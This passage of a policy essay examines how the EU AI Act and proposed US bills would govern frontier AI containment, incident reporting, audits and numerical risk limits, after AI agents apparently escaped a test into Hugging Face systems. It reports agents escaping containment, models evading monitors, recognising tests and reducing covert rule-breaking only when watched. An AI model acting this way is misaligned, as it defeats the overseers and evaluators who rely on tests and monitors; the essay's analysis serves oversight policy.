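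If the cause lies in training, nobody can yet say what measure would have been enough. The AI Office could still fault a developer for weak containment, but it would struggle to identify what the developer should have done to the model itself.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption puts pre-release testing beyond the AI Office's reach. They have a good argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Zhang Ying combines these definitions in a Chinese legal analysis, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), and concludes that it is open to interpretation whether Article 55 applies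 to a model still in internal testing. If it doesn't, the Office probably can't demand access to evaluate the model either, because that power uses the same definition.

Supporters of a broader reading can point out that Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development", and that the preamble's reference to the entire lifecycle would mean little if nothing before release counted. The lawyers reply that a flaw that enters a model during training can still cause harm after release, so Article 55 could require a provider to deal with risks from development even if it does not govern the development stage.

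Although Hugging Face's systems were real, the agents' accidental escape into them hardly counts as "testing in real world conditions", which the Act excludes from its exemption for testing. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data.

The broader reading is more convincing for models that a company already uses. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. The preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights aren't affected. The exemption might not cover an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot, or one that broke into another company's systems and exposed personal data.

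The exemption is also weaker for a new version of a model that is already on sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later versions built on the same main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Article 55 therefore probably still applies to a developer testing an upgrade of a released model, although the guidelines don't bind courts.

The exemption is strongest for a new model that has never left the testing team. But this may also be the developer's most capable model and the one it understands least. The AI Office can avoid part of the dispute by asking about a company's general security practices, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the market that Article 55 clearly covers.

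### Which incidents a developer must report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required it to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

Like the research exemption, the definition of a serious incident gives reason for doubt. The Act covers four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent enters a company's network and copies internal files, that doesn't clearly fit any of them. It might count as a rights violation if the files contained personal data, or as harm to property if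 the repairs were expensive. The definition also refers to a malfunction of an AI "system", although Article 55 concerns models.

The Act sets no number of days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but the EU's code of practice does. Developers that sign the code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in such a breach. Because the code is voluntary, a developer could miss that deadline and still argue that it had complied with the Act.

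Neither text clearly covers a near miss. If an agent gets out of its test environment and tries but fails to enter a hospital's network, the developer probably has nothing to report because nobody is harmed, even though the attempt reveals the same weakness as a successful attack. A member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that people in aviation and medicine learned to manage risk partly through incident reports. In their open letter, the scientists propose that developers report all security incidents involving a containment failure to an international body, which would eventually make them public.

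The AI Office's request for information about all containment breaches partly makes up for this gap. A company that had no duty to report a near miss must still answer truthfully when the Office asks about it. But the Office has to know enough to ask, and so far it is known to have asked only two companies.

### How a developer can show its effort

Developers that follow the code of practice write a model report as well as a safety framework. The report explains which tests the developer ran on a particular model, what they found and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. If an agent escapes, the AI Office can check what happened against the framework to see whether the developer followed it. It can't tell from the documents whether the developer left out an unfavourable test. The report isn't due until the model is released, so a model that escapes during earlier testing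 may not have one.

The code also requires developers to allocate responsibility for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission study published in October 2026, examines this commitment and provides a checklist. The four responsibilities are overseeing how the company manages risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and independently checking that the process works. For containment, the head of the testing team might own the risk, a risk officer might monitor it, an internal auditor might check the controls, and a board committee might oversee them all. Each of these people needs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

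A record of who was responsible helps the Office trace what happened to a warning. Zhang's article in 虎嗅网 cites security experts who found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May but let the training continue. The Office could ask who received that information and whether they had the authority to stop the run. An organisation chart can't prove that they would have used that authority. Records of runs that the responsible person stopped would be better evidence.

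A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer claims that an agent won't reach outside systems during a test. Its evidence might be that the barrier around the test fails in 1 run out of 100, and that a monitor misses 1 in 10 of the agents that get through. If the two failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in 1 run out of 1,000. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one unnoticed escape is 63 percent.

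The assumption of independence could also be wrong. A model skilled enough to get through the barrier may also be skilled enough to hide from the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor catches none of the escapes, and the true figure is 1 in 100. A safety case is useful mainly because it makes such assumptions visible, so the AI Office can challenge them. But a safety case can't prove that the developer thought of every way the model could escape, and its figures usually come from the developer's own tests.

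Outside audits reduce this dependence on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

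Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its surrounding software. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says the AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Office wants evaluators to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A high score would not show that the company gave the evaluator enough access.

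The Office can now also demand access to check a company's account itself. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and call for the EU to verify providers' computing use and test results. Before the Office had this power, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share in June, The Next Web reported. But the enforcement unit had only 36 people in late July, according to The Next Web, so it can closely examine only a few models at a time.

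Employees may be the best source of information that a company leaves out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel that the AI Office has opened for them. An engineer who knows of an unreported escape could tell the Office which logs to request. Since the Commission normally has to prove a breach before fining a company, such a tip could decide a case that the company's documents would leave unresolved.

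## Whether the law should set a number instead

Article 55 gives no figure for "adequate" cybersecurity, so the EU's AI Office has to decide company by company what it means. Legislators could instead set a number in advance, as they did for arsenic in drinking water. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the best-known economic analysis of this choice. Kaplow calls a law a rule if its content is settled before people act, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a standard if an authority supplies the content afterwards, as with a ban on driving at "excessive speed". Standards in this sense are open-ended duties, not technical standards like EN 18286.

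### When a rule is worth its cost

A rule costs more to write, because someone has to study the problem and choose the figure. An open-ended duty costs more to apply, because each company has to predict what an authority will accept, and the authority has to work out the answer in each case. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while an open-ended duty costs D to write and d to apply. In this simplified version of Kaplow's argument, the rule is cheaper overall if the number of applications, n, satisfies

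n > (R − D) ÷ (d − r).

Suppose a numerical rule for content marking costs €20 million to write, because experts must build a shared test for detectors and agree on maximum error rates, while a vague duty costs €2 million. Suppose also that checking one detector costs €5,000 with the rule and €100,000 without it. The rule would then pay for itself after about 190 checks. More than 100 organisations have signed the marking section of the EU code, and they must retest their detectors regularly, so they could reach 190 checks within a year or two.

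A figure is harder to justify for catastrophic risk. Ten frontier developers that each release three major models a year make 30 release decisions annually. If a usable figure cost €200 million to develop and saved €1 million per decision, it would take more than six years to pay for itself, and it would probably be out of date long before then. The decisions also differ more from each other, so a figure for how much a model knows about viruses can't be reused for a model that evades monitoring.

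Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is settled. A marking rule could set one error rate for a 200-word text and another for a 1,000-word text. The objection that no single figure suits all content is therefore a reason to write a more detailed rule rather than to leave out figures.

Timing matters as well as cost. If a court decides what a duty required only after a mass-casualty attack, the decision comes too late for the victims. But an authority can examine each model before release without the law setting a fixed number, and 30 releases a year would be few enough to make this practical.

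### The case for numbers

If the law set a maximum error rate of 1 percent, a company whose detector wrongly flags 0.8 percent of human-made images would know that it complied, whereas under a duty to keep errors "low" it would have to guess. American courts don't require laws to be that certain, since a vague duty can still give fair notice, but the certainty would help a company decide whether to spend another million on its detector.

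A number also makes it easier to treat companies equally. National authorities will enforce most of the EU's marking duty, and without a number, one country could accept an error rate that another punishes.

A numerical limit also makes weak effort harder to excuse. Managers under pressure to release a model can persuade themselves that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but not that a measured 3 percent meets a 1 percent limit. They could choose an easier test, so the law would have to specify the test as well as the limit.

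### Probability targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret in their guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure. They derived the figure from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents, or about one per 10 million flight hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them.

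No manufacturer can test for such a rate directly. Showing it with 95 percent confidence would require one aircraft to fly for about 340,000 years without the failure. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from laboratory tests and years of service. If three independent hydraulic systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1 in a billion.

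This method doesn't extend to software. Parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but a programming error causes a failure whenever the wrong conditions arise. The main industry standard for aviation software therefore sets no failure rate and instead requires more thorough development and checking where an error would be more dangerous. An AI model is more like software than like a hydraulic pump, so even aviation's example supports process requirements for AI at least as much as numerical limits.

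The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor. Operators estimate the risk by mapping the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Worldwide, power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Those reactors had older designs, so the record doesn't refute the estimates for newer ones, but it is a reason to treat those estimates with caution. Like Britain's tolerability figures, the American benchmark guides regulators' decisions but is not a legal limit.

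### Why a severe AI risk is hard to put a number on

AI developers can also break a risk into steps, but they don't know the rate for each step. Suppose that between 1 and 10 groups a year seriously try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, that the safeguards have a 1 to 10 percent chance of failing to stop a given group, and that the model's help then has a 1 to 10 percent chance of leading to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.0001 expected attacks a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.1. A legal limit of 0.001 would fall within that range, so the developer could claim to meet it while a critic could claim that the risk is 100 times the limit.

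Measuring what a model can do is easier than measuring risk, but the tests quickly become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to build harder ones, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. METR had earlier found that time horizons doubled every four months, and the update shows that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a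 year, so an official who reviewed a capability limit annually would be working with a figure set for much less capable models.

The update also included open-ended tasks, which are hard to score. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are informative but depend on the scorer's judgment. A legal limit would more naturally apply to coding tasks that a computer can score, even if the greater danger came from a model's judgment.

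Better access only partly solves the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence that Anthropic let METR see about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so other experts can't check the conclusions.

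Models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one from each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

The same year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this recognition reduced the misbehaviour. The model would have met a legal limit of 1 percent on these tests, although it might have broken rules covertly more often in real use.

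A company can pass a test for a numerical limit without meeting that limit in ordinary use, as Volkswagen did. Software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. A developer can also train a model on questions similar to those in the official test, which raises its score without making it equally safe in other situations.

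A legal minimum can also become the target. If the law allows 1 percent false alarms, a company that could cheaply reach 0.1 percent has no legal reason to do so. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by keeping an open-ended duty in addition to the number. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, so a company that stopped at 1 percent could still lose a negligence case.

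### Proposals for risk thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose stating directly how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a threshold for capabilities, because a capability matters only if it leads to harm.

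Koessler and her co-authors recommend that a company use a risk threshold to help choose a capability threshold, then rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model. They consider current risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases directly. If a company will tolerate an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a major cyberattack each year, its experts would estimate how much hacking skill in a model would create that chance, then test the model for that level of skill. The experts' estimate is still uncertain, but everyone can see which level of risk they were aiming for. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, which would take that choice away from the companies that profit from a release.

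In 2025, Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues tried to calculate part of the risk of losing control of AI. They estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four simplified games. When the stronger model's advantage was comparable to that of a chess player who wins about 10 out of 11 games, oversight succeeded between 9 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the game. A regulator who wanted to use this method to set a legal figure would first have to decide which game most resembles real oversight.

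### Practices, revisable figures and defended figures

Lawmakers can avoid estimating the risk by requiring a short list of practices. They could require developers to restrict who can copy a model's weights, fix known security flaws within a set time, and keep models with hacking skills disconnected from the internet during tests unless the developer justifies an exception. Such a list would require the kind of cheap, known fixes that companies often omitted in the data-breach cases.

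The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, takes this approach to government testing. Developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model if they refused, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An official can easily check whether a developer handed over its weights, but deciding which test result should stop a release is much harder, and a list of practices doesn't settle it.

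An expert body could set figures and revise them as tests improve. The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The requirements could include numbers but wouldn't have to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has also proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models.

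Letting experts revise the figure keeps it more current, but they still need reliable measurements, and companies will lobby them. The legislature can also limit their power too much. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the scope threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better algorithms allowed a developer to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

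Alternatively, each company could set its own figure and defend it to a regulator. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes how developers that follow the EU code already estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks and report to the AI Office. If one developer estimated a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a severe attack and another estimated 1 in 100 for a similar model, the Office could ask them to explain the difference. This approach uses what each company knows about its own model. But every company has a reason to choose a low estimate, and if they all do, comparing their estimates won't reveal it.

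### Outside evaluators in two federal drafts

Legislators can also delegate the judgment to approved outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would both do this, but with very different safeguards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. Politico published Anthropic's draft in October.

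| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | The Under Secretary licenses them and can revoke the licence | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by a temporary order that the developer can challenge | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| Power to set standards later | Yes | No |
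| State laws such as SB 53 | Overridden | Overridden, with extra limits on states' power to suspend a model |

The FRONTIER Act would correct a central weakness of SB 53, which lets a developer comply just by keeping a vague promise. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough.

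The evaluator would have to apply an open-ended test, though. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. It would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $10 million on a precaution that would halve the risk. The Hand formula would clearly require that precaution. The Under Secretary could also require such precautions through the minimum requirements, but the bill's definition compares total benefit with total risk, not the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents.

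Applicants for a licence would propose their own tests and metrics, and explain how they would keep them up to date. That suits a field where tests quickly become outdated. But two licensed evaluators could then set different limits for the same model, and the developer could hire the more lenient one.

Anthropic's draft would make that problem worse. In Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warns that evaluators without licences or standards would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator would still know that it could lose the next contract if its report was harsh.

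Under the draft, the government could have a model blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. As in SB 53, these figures measure the size of the harm and not its likelihood, so a judge would still have to decide whether a 2 percent chance of such an attack within a year is an imminent risk.

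The judge would decide without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This objection is a little overstated, since the judge must consider that harm to decide whether the risk exists. Involving a court also makes sense because an administration could use a power to block models against a company it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act instead addresses that danger by making preliminary orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90 unless renewed, and by requiring the Commerce Secretary to justify them if the developer asks for a hearing (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

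The draft's rigidity is harder to defend, because it would override state safety laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Only Congress could then tighten the rules, even though models' time horizons might grow eightfold in a year. Hashim does say the draft handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

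Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill put existing proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also said the company would revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that a bill circulated in Congress becomes a starting point for negotiation, so its omissions matter even if Anthropic would accept more.

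Licensing alone won't guarantee good evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. They also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

The supervisor would have little evidence from actual disasters. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it approved turned out not to be safe enough. Suppose a lax evaluator approves five models that each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. After five years, there would still be about a 78 percent chance that none of them had caused one. The supervisor would therefore have to judge evaluators by their methods, long before it could tell from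 results which had been too lenient.
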